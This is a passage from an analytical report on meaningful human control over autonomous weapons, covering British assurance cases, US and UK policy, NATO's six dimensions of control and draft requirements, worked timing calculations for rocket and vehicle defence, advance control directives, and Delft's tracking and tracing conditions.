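British practice relies heavily on the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The best-known kind is the safety case, which Def Stan 00-056 requires for defence systems. Whoever writes an assurance case has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, which a checklist does not require, so a reviewer can challenge the reasoning as well as the test results.

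The same method could support a claim about human control. For a gun that defends a fixed base against small drones, the main claim might be that a trained crew of two can recognise and stop wrong engagements in time, against up to ten drones at once, in airspace closed to civil aircraft. The argument in the table is an invented example.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
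| The crew can recognise a wrong target | Trials that mix friendly drones and false tracks with real threats | Crews accept more false alerts than the agreed limit |
| The crew has time to act | Decision times, compared with the last moment at which a stop command works | One crew in ten decides too late |
| The stop command works | Live firings, including some with a damaged data link | The gun goes on firing after the command |
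| The gun stays within its limits | Tests at the edges of its sector and time limit | It fires outside either |
| Crews in service resemble crews in the trials | Training records, duty rosters and repeat assessments | Staff shortages leave one person at the console |
| Conditions remain as stated | Records of air traffic, software versions and enemy tactics | Civil flights resume, or 30 drones arrive together |

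A reviewer could accept all six rows and still reject the main claim. The first trial might show that crews recognise nearly every wrong target, and the second that they nearly always decide in time. But if the second trial used only easy targets, the crews might recognise the difficult ones too late to stop the gun. The case needs a trial that measures recognition and timing together. Finding such gaps is the main advantage of writing the argument down.

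The last two rows concern events after approval. If the army moves the gun to a base near a civil airport, the claim no longer covers it, even if the weapon is unchanged. The approval therefore applies to a weapon, a crew and a set of conditions together. Civil authorities also attach conditions to aircraft approvals, but a weapon, unlike an airline's aircraft, faces an enemy trying to push it outside those conditions.

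Assurance cases can also fail badly. An RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. He recommended calling such documents "risk cases", to remind the people writing them to look for danger. The Army's confidence in Patriot after 1991 was a similar mistake. A weapon's years of service are weak evidence of human control unless crews faced wrong targets in that time and stopped the weapon from engaging them.

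### Who decides what is appropriate

The United States and Britain each have a binding but general policy, along with standards that apply through contracts. Both also require separate legal reviews of new weapons.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Binding inside the ministry or department | Directive 3000.09 | JSP 936, Part 1 |
| Binding on a contractor if the contract includes it | MIL-STD-1472 and MIL-STD-46855 | Def Stan 00-251 and Def Stan 00-056 |
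| Who signs | Three senior officials for autonomous weapons that are not exempt; ordinary acquisition authorities for the rest | A duty holder, who is personally accountable for risks to life, accepts the safety case; senior officers oversee AI risks |
| Terms with no number | "appropriate levels", "readily understandable", "transparent feedback", "sufficient confidence" | "context-appropriate", "dependable", "acceptable" |

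The American procedure specifies more exactly who must sign, but only for a narrow group of weapons. The British procedure can use the same form of argument for any weapon, but the quality of that argument depends on the people who write and review it.

The argument for open wording is that weapons differ too much for a single number to suit them all. A rule that operators must have at least 30 seconds to decide would rule out a ship's last defence against a missile, but would be far too lenient for a planned strike on a building. American diplomats made this argument in 2016, according to Just Security, saying that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement changes with the environment. This is a good reason to keep a universal figure out of the directive, but it does not explain why a particular programme, with a known weapon and mission, should be free to set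 no figure of its own.

Critics have concentrated on the American directive's wording. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the reissued directive a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities of the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association made the same complaint about "appropriate levels of human judgment". Defining the phrase would help, but might only replace it with another general one. The more practical weakness is that a programme can choose its own acceptance criterion, test against it and declare itself compliant. If crews stop only 70 of 100 wrong engagements, neither country's policy prevents the programme from deciding afterwards that 70 was enough.

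Removing that freedom would not require a universal number. Each programme would have to state its criterion before the tests begin, give its reasons and have someone outside the programme accept both. The American reviews before development and before fielding would suit this, since the three officials could approve the criterion at the first and compare it with the test results at the second. Most defensive weapons, which leave their crews the least time to decide, would still not be covered because they are exempt from both reviews.

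## NATO's six dimensions of control and its draft system requirements

Under American and British policy, each weapon programme chooses its own acceptance criteria, with little guidance on what to measure. Researchers working through NATO have tried to provide that guidance by dividing human control into six dimensions, drafting system requirements for each one and collecting methods for achieving control. The work comes from the Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) Panel of NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO), which coordinates research by national laboratories. The draft requirements are advisory and bind a contractor only if a contract includes them.

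### From an exploratory team to a task group

An exploratory team, HFM-ET-178, started the work. Jurriaan van Diggelen's 2019 slides, *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control*, list its partners, including the US Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and TNO, the Dutch research organisation where he works. The slides also describe two opposed views. One is that battle is too fast for human involvement, so armed forces need autonomous AI, and that artificial ethics could even make war more humane. The other is that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee human control over individual attacks. The team asked what meaningful human control consists of. Both sides would need an answer, since even a ban requires someone to decide which weapons are under human control.

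The panel then held a workshop, HFM-322, in Berlin in October 2021 and published its proceedings in June 2023. Mary Cummings, whose Tomahawk experiment Sharkey had cited, gave a keynote. Participants also heard an argument that there can be no requirements for human control without metrics. Christopher Miller, who reported on the workshop, considered this overstated. He thought the field needed a definition, a test, a process and metrics, and that the group largely had the definition already.

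Most of the detailed work came from a task group, HFM-330, which spent four years on the subject. Its members came from seven countries and included Miller and van Diggelen, so Miller was partly judging his colleagues' work when he assessed the definition. NATO STO published the group's final report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, in December 2025. The draft requirements had appeared earlier in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a NATO symposium paper by two Dstl researchers, Boardman and McNeish. Boardman belonged to the task group, and the paper draws on its final report, which was still a draft in 2024. The paper carries a notice that it does not represent British policy.

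### A working description of control

The task group describes human control as people's ability to make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system, whether to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they don't, immediately or in the future. Because it includes future effects, the definition covers prior control. For example, a commander who marks a harbour as off limits before launching a weapon prevents an effect that might otherwise occur an hour later.

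An earlier version, by Boardman and Butcher, referred to choices that "enable the best possible operational outcomes". This made control depend partly on results, so a crew could understand everything, choose freely and still not count as having control because the outcome was not the best possible. The newer wording avoids this by referring only to what people are able to do.

Boardman and Butcher also distinguished *meaningful* control, which serves law and ethics, from *effective* control, which serves military performance. The working description covers both, which helps an engineer who has to design one console for both purposes. But, like function allocation, it does not by itself meet the ethical demand for a human decision, and it does not mention responsibility. Heijnen (2024), another TNO member of the task group, writes that meaningful human control generally means that people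 remain both in control of military AI and morally responsible for it. Boardman and McNeish deal with responsibility separately, through clear lines of accountability and an organisational culture in which people report mistakes.

### The six dimensions in one engagement

The exploratory team divides the ability to control a system into six dimensions, and a crew can have more or less of each. A scenario in van Diggelen's slides can illustrate all six. In it, a warship's crew notices small boats moving towards the ship. Some are probably fishing boats, a fast one is probably an attack craft, and an object in the air is probably a drone. A military helicopter is also in the area. This section adds an invented gun that can track boats and fire at them by itself, and the other details below are also invented.

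**Freedom of choice** is the degree to which the user can choose from all possible courses of action. The crew could fire at the fast boat, fire a warning shot, call it by radio, turn the ship away or ask the helicopter to take a closer look. If the console offers only "engage" and "ignore", and the crew has no time to arrange anything else, most of these choices are unavailable in practice.

**Ability to affect the system's behaviour** depends on the controls the system provides. If the only control is a switch that turns off the whole gun, the crew cannot spare one boat while firing at another. The crew may also affect the system's behaviour in advance, for example by drawing a line around a fishing ground and setting the gun not to fire inside it.

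**Time** means having long enough to take in the information, decide and change what the system does. Both the speed of the attack and the system's design limit this time. A sensor that detects the boats' change of course earlier gives the crew more time, even if the gun stays the same.

**Understanding of the situation** has to be accurate enough for an informed choice. The crew needs to know whether the people on the slow boats are hauling in nets or preparing weapons, and whether the helicopter is in the line of fire.

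**Understanding of the system** covers the system's current state, the source and quality of its information, and the reasons for its recommendations. A "probable" label beside a boat could be based on speed alone or on speed, a camera image and a radio intercept, which deserve different amounts of trust. The crew also needs to know which mode the gun is in, as the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown apparently did not.

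**Ability to predict** means knowing how the system will behave in different circumstances, and how weather, terrain and the information environment will affect it. If a fishing boat crosses in front of the attack craft, the crew should know whether the gun will pause, keep firing or switch targets. They should also know whether rough seas or jamming would change that.

These dimensions can work against one another. A console with ten options gives the crew more freedom than one with two, but it takes longer to use. Explaining every classification helps the crew understand the system but leaves them less time to look at the boats. A high score on one dimension cannot make up for a very low score on another. A crew with perfect information and a good stop button has only nominal control if the gun fires before anyone can read the screen. An average of the six scores could hide a complete loss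 of control, so a project would do better to set a minimum score for each dimension.

The six dimensions omit Sharkey's requirement that the operator take an active cognitive part in the attack. They describe the conditions for an informed choice, but even when all of them are met, a tired or overconfident operator may still approve whatever the computer recommends. Only a trial with real operators would show whether that happens.

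### The draft requirements

Boardman and McNeish set out nine example requirements based on the dimensions. Each uses "SHALL", which marks a binding requirement in engineering. The table paraphrases the requirements but keeps the original words in square brackets. These words mark where a project has to supply its own measurable criteria.

| Dimension | What must be provided | Blank to fill |
|---|---|---|
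| Freedom of choice | Enough choice for a trained person to change what the system does | [sufficient freedom of choice] |
| Ability to affect behaviour | Functions with which a trained person can change what the system does | [sufficient functionality] |
| Ability to affect behaviour | A way for a trained person to limit the system's effects, for example by time, area or type of action | None |
| Time | Time for a trained person to understand the situation and the system, predict what it will do, decide whether to step in, and do so | [sufficient time] |
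| Understanding of the situation | Information that gives a trained person an accurate enough picture of what is happening now | [sufficiently accurate] |
| Understanding of the situation | Information that gives a trained person an accurate enough picture of the likely conditions when the system later acts unsupervised | [sufficiently accurate] |
| Understanding of the system | Information that gives a trained person an accurate enough picture of the system's state | [sufficiently accurate] |
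| Ability to predict | Information from which a trained person can predict the system's behaviour in the given situation and environment | [sufficient accuracy] |
| Ability to predict | Training environments in which staff can learn how the system behaves, and where its limits are, in the conditions they can reasonably expect | None |

Seven of the nine requirements have a blank, and the blanks cover most of what a tester would need to know. The paper defines a requirement as a statement that is, among other things, "unambiguous, testable or measurable". By that definition, the seven are only templates until a project fills them in. Boardman and McNeish expect each project to do its own analysis, add measurable criteria and write acceptance tests, many of which would involve users in live or simulated conditions.

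The NATO draft leaves each project to decide what is sufficient, as does the phrase "sufficient time for deliberation", which engineers criticised in 2016. But the draft puts such terms in brackets, so a reviewer who finds "[sufficient time]" in a contract can see that the value has not been set. Without brackets, "appropriate levels of human judgment" can pass through a whole programme before anyone notices that it has no value attached.

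The two requirements without brackets are also imprecise. "Suitable" training environments could mean a full simulator or a slide presentation. The requirement for limits is easier to check, because a tester can draw a boundary on the map and see whether the weapon stays inside it. But time, area and type of action are only examples, and the draft requires one or more of them. A weapon that lets its commander set a time limit but not an area could meet this requirement, even though the commander would have little idea of what it might hit.

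The requirement about future conditions usefully adds to the earlier lists because it applies to a weapon that nobody can supervise. Boardman and McNeish write that supervision may fail because an enemy cuts communications, the weapon has to react too fast, or there are too many systems for the available people. In such cases, what the commander knows at launch has to remain true until the weapon acts. Suppose a drone will search a stretch of road in 40 minutes' time. A tester could ask commanders to predict what civilian traffic it will meet, then compare their predictions with the actual traffic. If the predictions are usually wrong, the project would have to shorten the delay or reduce the search area.

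### Filling a blank

Some of the blanks are easier for a project to fill than others. For time, a project can compare how many seconds a crew needs with how many an attack allows. Understanding has established measures, which generally compare what operators believe with what is true. Freedom of choice has no obvious unit. A designer could raise a simple count of the options on the console by adding useless ones. A better measure might be how often, across a range of scenarios, the console offers the action that experienced officers consider best.

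Even a blank that looks simple to fill in can lead to a misleading test. One requirement is that a crew can predict the system's behaviour with "[sufficient accuracy]". For the ship's gun, testers could show a crew 200 recorded situations, each with one boat marked, and ask whether the gun would fire at it. A project might require 95% correct answers. But if the gun would fire in only 10 of the 200 situations, an operator who always answers "no" gets 190 right and passes with 95%, without understanding the gun at all. The project needs separate pass marks for the boats the gun would attack and the boats it would leave alone. The test should also include many situations in which the gun would attack a fishing boat, because the crew would have to intervene in those.

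The figures in this example are invented, but they show what someone has to choose to fill in a bracket: the quantity, the pass mark, the mix of situations and the people who take the test. Car engineers partly solve a similar problem by sorting hazards according to how many drivers could keep control, but the NATO draft has no comparable scale.

### Where workload, training and interfaces fit

Workload affects most of the six dimensions, although it is not one of them. A crew that can identify one boat and stop the gun in time may fail with twelve, because it has to divide the same amount of time among them. It may also forget which boats it has already checked. Each filled blank should therefore state the load at which it applies, such as the number of boats, the crew's other duties and the length of the watch. Otherwise, a project could fill in "[sufficient time]" with a figure that is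 accurate only under a light load, then deploy the gun under a heavier one.

Eight of the nine requirements refer to an "appropriately trained" person. The draft does not put these words in brackets, but they need a value as much as the bracketed terms do. A manufacturer's test team may know a system well enough to pass every trial, while the soldiers who take it over get two weeks' instruction. Army evaluators found a similar gap in Patriot training. A project could avoid this by specifying which course the operators in the acceptance test have taken, how long ago they took it and what score they reached.

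Interface design bears most directly on the dimensions. Controls determine how far the crew can affect the system, and displays carry the information for understanding and prediction. The dimension of understanding is that the human has sufficient understanding, whereas the matching requirement is that the system provides the information for it. A display could contain every necessary fact and still leave the crew confused, and van Diggelen's slides list information overload among the difficulties of such situations. A tester who checked only the contents of the screen could therefore verify that the requirement was met without validating that the display gave the crew sufficient understanding.

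### Seventeen methods

By the time of its final report, the task group described control as a property of a whole organisation and its technology over the system's life. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, which summarises NATO's press release, the group identified 17 potential methods for ensuring control, ranging from design guidelines to measures of situation awareness and organisational training. The group found no universal solution and recommended a human-centred design process that involves stakeholders from the early stages.

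NATO STO's final report opens by classifying control as real-time or prior, individual or shared, and direct or indirect. A planner who sets a no-fire area after consulting a lawyer and an intelligence officer exercises prior, shared control. One of the report's scenarios involves an armed ground robot in a tunnel, where rock may block the radio signal a supervisor would rely on. The report also distinguishes older planning and search software from deep learning and generative AI. This matters for prediction because deep learning systems have no list of rules like those engineers can often trace in a planning program.

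The methods are easiest to understand by applying them to the ship's gun.

Design guidelines bring knowledge about people into a project before the design is fixed. In the process Boardman and McNeish describe, designers start from the users' needs and the context of use, analyse the tasks, decide which ones the person will do and which the machine will do, and test whether people can use the result. They also manage the loss of human involvement as a risk, and reassess it whenever the division of tasks changes. For the gun, a designer might first have the crew confirm each target, then find in a trial that operators confirm boats without looking at the camera image. The designer would record this in the risk register as a loss of control. The designer could then show the image next to the confirmation button, or reduce the number of boats each operator has to confirm, and run the trial again.

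Measures of situation awareness check whether the information has reached the crew. In a common type of test, an instructor pauses a simulated attack, hides the displays and asks the crew where the helicopter is, which boats are likely to be civilian and which boat will reach the ship first. These questions correspond to the three levels of situation awareness. The instructor then scores the answers against the simulation. The score could fill the "[sufficiently accurate]" blanks if the questions cover what the crew needs for its decision. It would not show that the crew would act on what it knows, so the trial also has to record whether anyone stops the gun.

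Boardman and McNeish want organisational training to give everyone involved in deploying and using a system, not just the person at the console, an understanding of its capabilities and limitations. They want commanders included in training and testing, and both to reflect the particular place and threat. After each mission, a debrief should examine how people used the system as well as how well it worked, and staff need a way to report misuse or a loss of control. If the gun mistakes a fishing boat for an attack craft in one exercise, the next crew should practise handling that error. Before 2003, the Army had not trained crews in this way on Patriot's known errors.

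By 2019, van Diggelen was also applying a related technique, team design patterns, to human control. A pattern is a reusable description of how people and machines share a recurring job. In one pattern for the gun, the machine could classify every boat and the crew approve every shot. In another, the machine could deal with boats that clearly match criteria the crew has set, and pass the doubtful ones to the crew. The second pattern leaves the crew more time for difficult decisions, but depends on the machine recognising which boats are doubtful. In the Tornado engagement, Patriot's computer showed the crew a missile symbol with no indication that the classification was uncertain. Comparing patterns on paper lets a team find such weaknesses with little effort. Van Diggelen and colleagues later proposed methods for analysing, designing and evaluating human control.

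### The bow-tie model

The task group drew up what it calls a holistic bow-tie model to show how the 17 methods relate to one another. In the model, the person and the machine form a small system inside an organisation, which is part of a society. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, published after NATO announced the report on 14 January 2026, adds that the model extends to larger systems such as Earth and space.

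The Tornado shootdown shows why the levels should be considered together. The misleading symbol on the Patriot crew's display was a human-machine problem, while the crew's poor communications and training were organisational problems. A better symbol would have helped the crew, but they would still have lacked a direct link to headquarters.

A programme could use the model to find gaps by placing each of its control measures at the appropriate level. It might notice, for example, that it has spent heavily on displays but has no procedure for reporting errors. The model is less useful for deciding whether a weapon is acceptable, because placing a training course at the organisational level does not establish how good the course has to be. The outermost levels are also well beyond a contractor's control, so requirements at those levels would have to fall on governments or armed forces.

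### How many of Miller's four needs the work meets

The workshop's argument about metrics holds for some requirements but not others. A tester can check whether a gun accepts a geographic limit by giving it one. The result is yes or no, so no scale of human control is needed, which supports Miller's view that the claim was overstated. But a tester cannot check whether a crew's understanding is "sufficiently accurate" without some way of measuring accuracy, and most of the draft requirements also depend on some kind of measure.

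Judging by the group's draft requirements and NATO's account of the final report, the work meets two of Miller's four needs (definition and process) and part of a third (metrics), but it does not provide a general test.

Engineers can use the working description as a definition, although it has no legal force and states have not agreed on a definition of their own. The process is the most developed part. Boardman and McNeish describe a cycle that runs from law and policy through design, testing, training and mission planning to use and debriefing. A programme can apply the 17 methods during this cycle.

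Measures of situation awareness cover the crew's understanding of events, and some can be adapted to cover its understanding of the system. Freedom of choice is much harder to measure. Miller proposed an ethical version of neglect tolerance, which is how long people can leave a system unattended. NATO STO's summary of the symposium where Boardman and McNeish presented their paper still called for "robust evaluation metrics" and warned that human factors could become "the first victim of speed (again)". The summary predates the final report, but Nordic Defence Sector's account of that report is also cautious, saying that the group hopes its methods will form a basis for further research into practical solutions.

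A test would have to combine the measures with pass marks and determine whether a particular system meets them. The draft requirements provide a form for such a test but let each project set its own pass marks. They do not require anyone outside the project to approve those marks, so projects could set lenient ones, as they can under American and British policy.

Conditions may also change after the test. If the ship moves to busier waters, the values for time and understanding may no longer hold. Boardman and McNeish consider rapid reassessment during an operation necessary but expect it to be difficult. They also warn that people can control each system separately but lose control when the systems work together. Suppose two ships have the same gun and share their tracks, and each gun has passed every test on its own. The crew of one ship recognises a fishing boat and tells its gun to hold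 fire. Unless that decision reaches the other ship as quickly as the track did, the second gun may still attack the boat.

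## How much time is enough: a worked case of rapid defence

Time is the easiest of NATO's blanks to measure, but a time requirement is hard to satisfy when an attack lasts less than half a minute. An annex to the report of NATO's Berlin workshop describes such a scenario, called rapid defence, which features MANTIS, a German gun system that protects bases against rockets and mortar rounds.

### Three decisions at a base gate

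Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues describe a simplified case with a fictional weapon in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*. For months, terrorists have been attacking a military base in a city with cars full of explosives. The cars look like ordinary traffic until they near the gate, when the drivers accelerate. Buildings and staff are close to the gate, so the guards have very little time to respond even when they recognise an attack. The base commander therefore authorises remotely activated, rapid-fire guns that can stop a light vehicle.

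People make three decisions about these guns. The armed force decides to use such guns, the commander authorises them for a marked zone outside the gate, and a guard orders them to fire when the risk of an attack seems high. The guard's task depends on the guns' level of autonomy. The guard may pick out a hostile vehicle and order the guns to fire at it, or may give the order beforehand and let them fire automatically inside the zone. In either case, the base is too cramped to keep its own staff completely out of the zone, and the guard may mistake an innocent driver for an attacker, or the reverse.

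### A time budget for one rocket

The calculation is simpler for a rocket than for a car because a rocket's path is predictable once a radar has tracked it. Suppose a system like MANTIS has to stop a single rocket and an operator must approve the shot. All the timings are illustrative.

| Event | Seconds after detection |
|---|---|
| The radar detects the rocket | 0 |
| The computer classifies it and alerts the operator | 4 |
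| Last moment to launch the interceptor, 8 seconds before impact | 17 |
| Impact | 25 |

The operator has 25 − 4 − 8 = 13 seconds to check for friendly aircraft in the line of fire, consider where debris would fall, and approve or refuse. Suppose that trained operators take a median of nine seconds, four fewer than they have. Half of their decisions still take longer than nine seconds, and some take much longer.

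Decision times usually have a long tail of slow responses, which a lognormal distribution describes well enough for this purpose. In such a distribution, the logarithms of the times follow the familiar bell curve. A spread (sigma) of 0.4 means that about two-thirds of decisions take between 6 and 13.4 seconds. The share of decisions made in time is then:

Φ(ln(13 ÷ 9) ÷ 0.4) = Φ(0.92) ≈ 0.82

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Operators therefore decide in time for about 82% of rockets. The time within which they make 95% of their decisions is:

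9 × e^(1.645 × 0.4) ≈ 17.4 seconds

This is 4.4 seconds more than the attack allows. To reach 95% within 13 seconds at the same spread, the median would have to fall to 13 ÷ e^(1.645 × 0.4), or about 6.7 seconds.

A project can close the gap in several ways, and each one is a requirement for a different part of the system.

| Part of the system | Change that would reach 95% by itself |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Detect the rocket 4.4 seconds earlier |
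| Interface | Make every decision about a quarter faster, so that the median falls to 6.7 seconds |
| Training | Keep the median at nine seconds but make slow decisions rarer, reducing the spread from 0.4 to about 0.22 |
| Procedure | Remove a fixed step of 4.4 seconds, such as a radio check, or complete it before the alert |

The table omits faster classification because it could not reach 95% alone. Even with instant classification, the operator would have 17 seconds and would decide in time for about 94% of rockets. Smaller changes can be combined to reach 95%. If the radar detected the rocket two seconds earlier, the operator's median decision time would need to fall only to about 7.8 seconds.

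Of these changes, earlier detection is safer because it gives the operator more time without taking anything away. A simpler display or a shorter procedure may save time by removing the information or the check that would have revealed a mistake. The test should therefore count only decisions that are timely and correct. If operators are right nine times in ten, regardless of how quickly they decide, the 82% falls to 74%.

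### What the filled blank has to say

The requirement might now read: "In at least 95% of realistic attacks by a single rocket, a trained operator makes a correct decision within 13 seconds of the alert." It specifies a single rocket because, if two arrive together and the same operator has to judge them one after the other, the operator will finish both in time in only about one attack in ten.

The requirement also has to specify what happens when the operator is too slow. If the system needs approval to fire, the rocket gets through. If the system fires unless the operator stops it, it fires without anyone having made a decision, and the operator has only nominal control over that shot, even though decision times may be identical in both designs.

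Showing with 95% confidence that operators' true success rate is at least 95% takes 59 successful trials without a failure, or more trials if there are any failures. Operators with a true rate of 95% would succeed 59 times in a row slightly less than one time in 20. Success in all of 20 trials is weak evidence, because operators with a true rate of only 90% would manage it about one time in eight. The trials also need to involve different operators, since one fast operator's results are little evidence of how the rest would perform.

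The timings are physically plausible, since a rocket that averages 300 metres per second covers 7.5 kilometres in 25 seconds. The decision times are harder to judge from past engagements. For the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, Hawley gave an upper limit of ten seconds, while the British board gave one minute. About 60% of the decisions in this example would be complete within ten seconds, and practically all of them within a minute. A requirement must therefore name the events that start and stop the clock. It also should not treat speed as success, because the Patriot crew decided in time but shot down a friendly aircraft. A real programme would have to replace the nine seconds and the spread of 0.4 with measurements of its own crews.

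### When no window is long enough

The car at the gate leaves even less time than the rocket. If the driver accelerates 100 metres from the gate and averages 15 metres per second, the car arrives in under seven seconds. The operators in the rocket example would decide fast enough in fewer than a quarter of such attacks, even if the guns needed no time to aim and fire. Earlier detection would help little, because the car looks like any other until it accelerates.

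That leaves prior control, which Boardman and McNeish write may be the only feasible kind for point defence, the close-range protection of a particular place or ship. Commanders can limit when, where and how the system acts, program its responses to particular situations, and set conditions under which it must shut down or abort. Boardman and McNeish want commanders to base these limits on who and what is in the area, how quickly the situation is changing and how much risk there is. They add that prior control is meaningful only if the people setting the limits have considered the moral and legal problems that might arise.

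Heijnen and colleagues name a ship's self-defence as one of the time-critical operations that call for AI. An invented case shows what prior control could involve there. A radar 20 metres above the water can see a missile flying at a height of five metres from about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives in about 90 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it takes about 30, and the crew may need most of that time to confirm the track and prepare the ship. The captain could decide in advance to let the ship's gun fire by itself, within these limits:

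| Limit | Captain's setting | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Within three kilometres of the ship, except towards a shipping lane to the east | Fly target drones just inside and just outside the boundary |
| Duration | 30 minutes, unless the captain renews it | Let the time run out before, during and after an attack |
| Target type | Objects below 100 metres that approach at more than 250 metres per second | Replay recorded tracks of missiles, helicopters and airliners |
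| Abort conditions | A friendly helicopter enters the line of fire, or the radar's accuracy falls below a set value | Simulate each condition while the gun is firing |

Testers can check all four without measuring anyone's reaction time, which makes prior control easier to verify than supervision. The tests may also reveal conflicts between the limits and the ship's safety. If the 30 minutes run out when a missile is five seconds away, a gun that stops at its limit leaves the ship undefended, so the captain has to decide beforehand whether the gun may finish an engagement it has begun. Passing the tests would show only that the gun stays within the captain's settings, not that those settings suit the waters around the ship.

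People apply most methods of controlling such a weapon well before an attack. Heijnen and colleagues list 15 methods and functions, and sort them by the time between a person's act of control and the behaviour it affects. For 11 of them, including a ban on use in cities, a fence around the system and the choice of training data, that time is more than a day. Only two work in under ten seconds: a remote operator taking over, and a system that adjusts its level of automation to the operator's workload. Heijnen and colleagues also say that methods are lacking to support the stage between development and use, when people configure a system for a particular mission. The captain sets the limits in the table at this stage.

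### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a method for making and recording such decisions, based on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. An advance control directive would record what a commander authorises an autonomous system to do while nobody can intervene. The commander who signs it would be responsible for the results.

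Devitt's argument depends on the difference between quick reactions, which training can speed up, and deliberate reasoning, which she argues nothing can speed up. Any deliberation must therefore happen before the attack. A commander would work through possible attacks in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would slow down events that are normally too fast to follow, such as a cyberattack, and speed up those too slow to hold anyone's attention, such as a long undersea patrol.

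The resulting directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it assumes, the missions and actions it permits, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each function. It would also cover safety procedures and the records the system must keep. During the mission, the system would compare what its sensors detect with the situations in the directive, and afterwards it would give the commander a record of what it did. Devitt also wants planners to consider inaction, for example whether an uncrewed vessel should reveal its position to help people on a stranded boat.

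The medical comparison can also be used to test whether the commander really made the decision. An advance care directive carries more legal weight if the patient was well informed and spoke with medical experts repeatedly, rather than in one hurried discussion. By the same reasoning, a commander who signs after seeing only selected facts, or treats the directive as a box to tick, has not made a responsible choice. An auditor could check which simulations the commander ran, which failures they included and what the commander changed as a result.

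However, Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, largely because patients' conditions change quickly and no conversation can cover every possibility. She replies that autonomous systems, unlike people, can be restricted to a few functions and cannot change their minds. That solves the problem of disobedience but makes the problem of changing circumstances worse. A doctor can notice that a directive no longer fits, whereas a machine that never departs from its directive will carry it out anyway. Devitt mentions the Falklands battle of Goose Green, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to satisfy law and ethics.

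### Whether an earlier decision is still control

Critics can argue that prior control gives no one control at the moment of attack. The commander approved a type of target last week, but nobody looks at the particular object before the gun fires at it today. If a child runs into the zone, the guard can do nothing. Devitt notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, as well as effective human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. A directive issued beforehand cannot meet the demand for timely intervention if nobody can intervene during the attack.

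Defenders of prior control reply that people still make the decision, but earlier, when they have time to think. An operator with seven seconds and a "fire" button is present at the attack but can hardly deliberate, whereas a commander with a week can consult a lawyer, test the settings and reject the weapon. Devitt compares prior control to planting a garden, where the gardener feels responsible for the harvest six months later.

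This reply is much stronger for the rocket than for the car. Few harmless objects fly like a rocket, and a rocket has nobody on board, so a commander can sensibly decide in advance to shoot down anything that flies like one. Aircraft would still be at risk. The F/A-18 shootdown began with a false track that Patriot classified as a ballistic missile, so the directive would need an abort condition for friendly aircraft nearby.

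Attackers at the gate deliberately look like everyone else. Suppose that 2,000 cars a day pass the base and that one driver in 5,000 accelerates towards the gate for an innocent reason, such as a stuck pedal or a medical emergency. In a month with one real attack, guns that fire at every accelerating car would fire at 12 innocent drivers and one attacker. Even after a week of careful thought, the commander could not tell which driver is which, but might choose a different defence, such as a barrier or a bend in the road that forces every car to slow down. Either one would also give the guards more time.

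The difference is how well a person can predict what the weapon will encounter, and how long that prediction stays accurate. Testers could measure both by extending the test in which commanders predict the traffic a drone will meet. They would replay several days of recorded sea and air traffic against a captain's directive and note when the ship's gun would first fire at something the captain would have spared. If this usually happens within six hours, a 30-minute authorisation may be defensible, but a week-long one is not.

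## Dutch engineering ethics: from philosophical conditions to design properties and experiments

A captain who lets a ship's gun fire by itself for 30 minutes may misjudge what will enter the area. Tests can estimate how often that will happen, but they can't determine who is responsible if the gun hits a fishing boat. Researchers in the Netherlands, mainly at Delft University of Technology and the research institute TNO, have based their accounts of human control on responsibility. The Delft group began with philosophy and worked towards design, while TNO has focused on how people and machines can divide the work.

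### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to prevent "responsibility gaps", in which an autonomous system causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. A government declaration that the commander always bears responsibility would not make it fair to convict a commander who lacked the knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity that criminal law usually requires. The case might also fail in court.

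They looked for a definition of control in the philosophy of free will. Some philosophers believe that responsibility depends on a special human power to escape ordinary causes. On that view, handing a decision to a machine might end human responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead used compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, provided they have rational control over them. They adapted a compatibilist theory by Fischer and Ravizza, in which a person controls an action, roughly, if the process behind it can respond to reasons and is the person's own. The result was two necessary conditions for control over an autonomous system:

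- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

A machine can satisfy the tracking condition without understanding any reasons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, compare such a machine to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity and so tracks only temperature. Similarly, a weapon tracks a reason if its behaviour changes whenever the facts behind that reason change. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also specify that the person in the tracing condition needs a proper moral and technical understanding of the system.

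A hypothetical munition that homes in on enemy radar signals shows how a weapon can fail the tracking condition. The commander wants to protect friendly aircraft and spare civilians. If the radar shuts down for good, the munition does not attack, so it tracks the commander's reason to protect aircraft. But if the enemy parks the radar beside a clinic, the munition still attacks, so it fails to track the reason to spare civilians. The commander could correct this by adding a sensor that detects buildings, or by using the munition only in empty desert.

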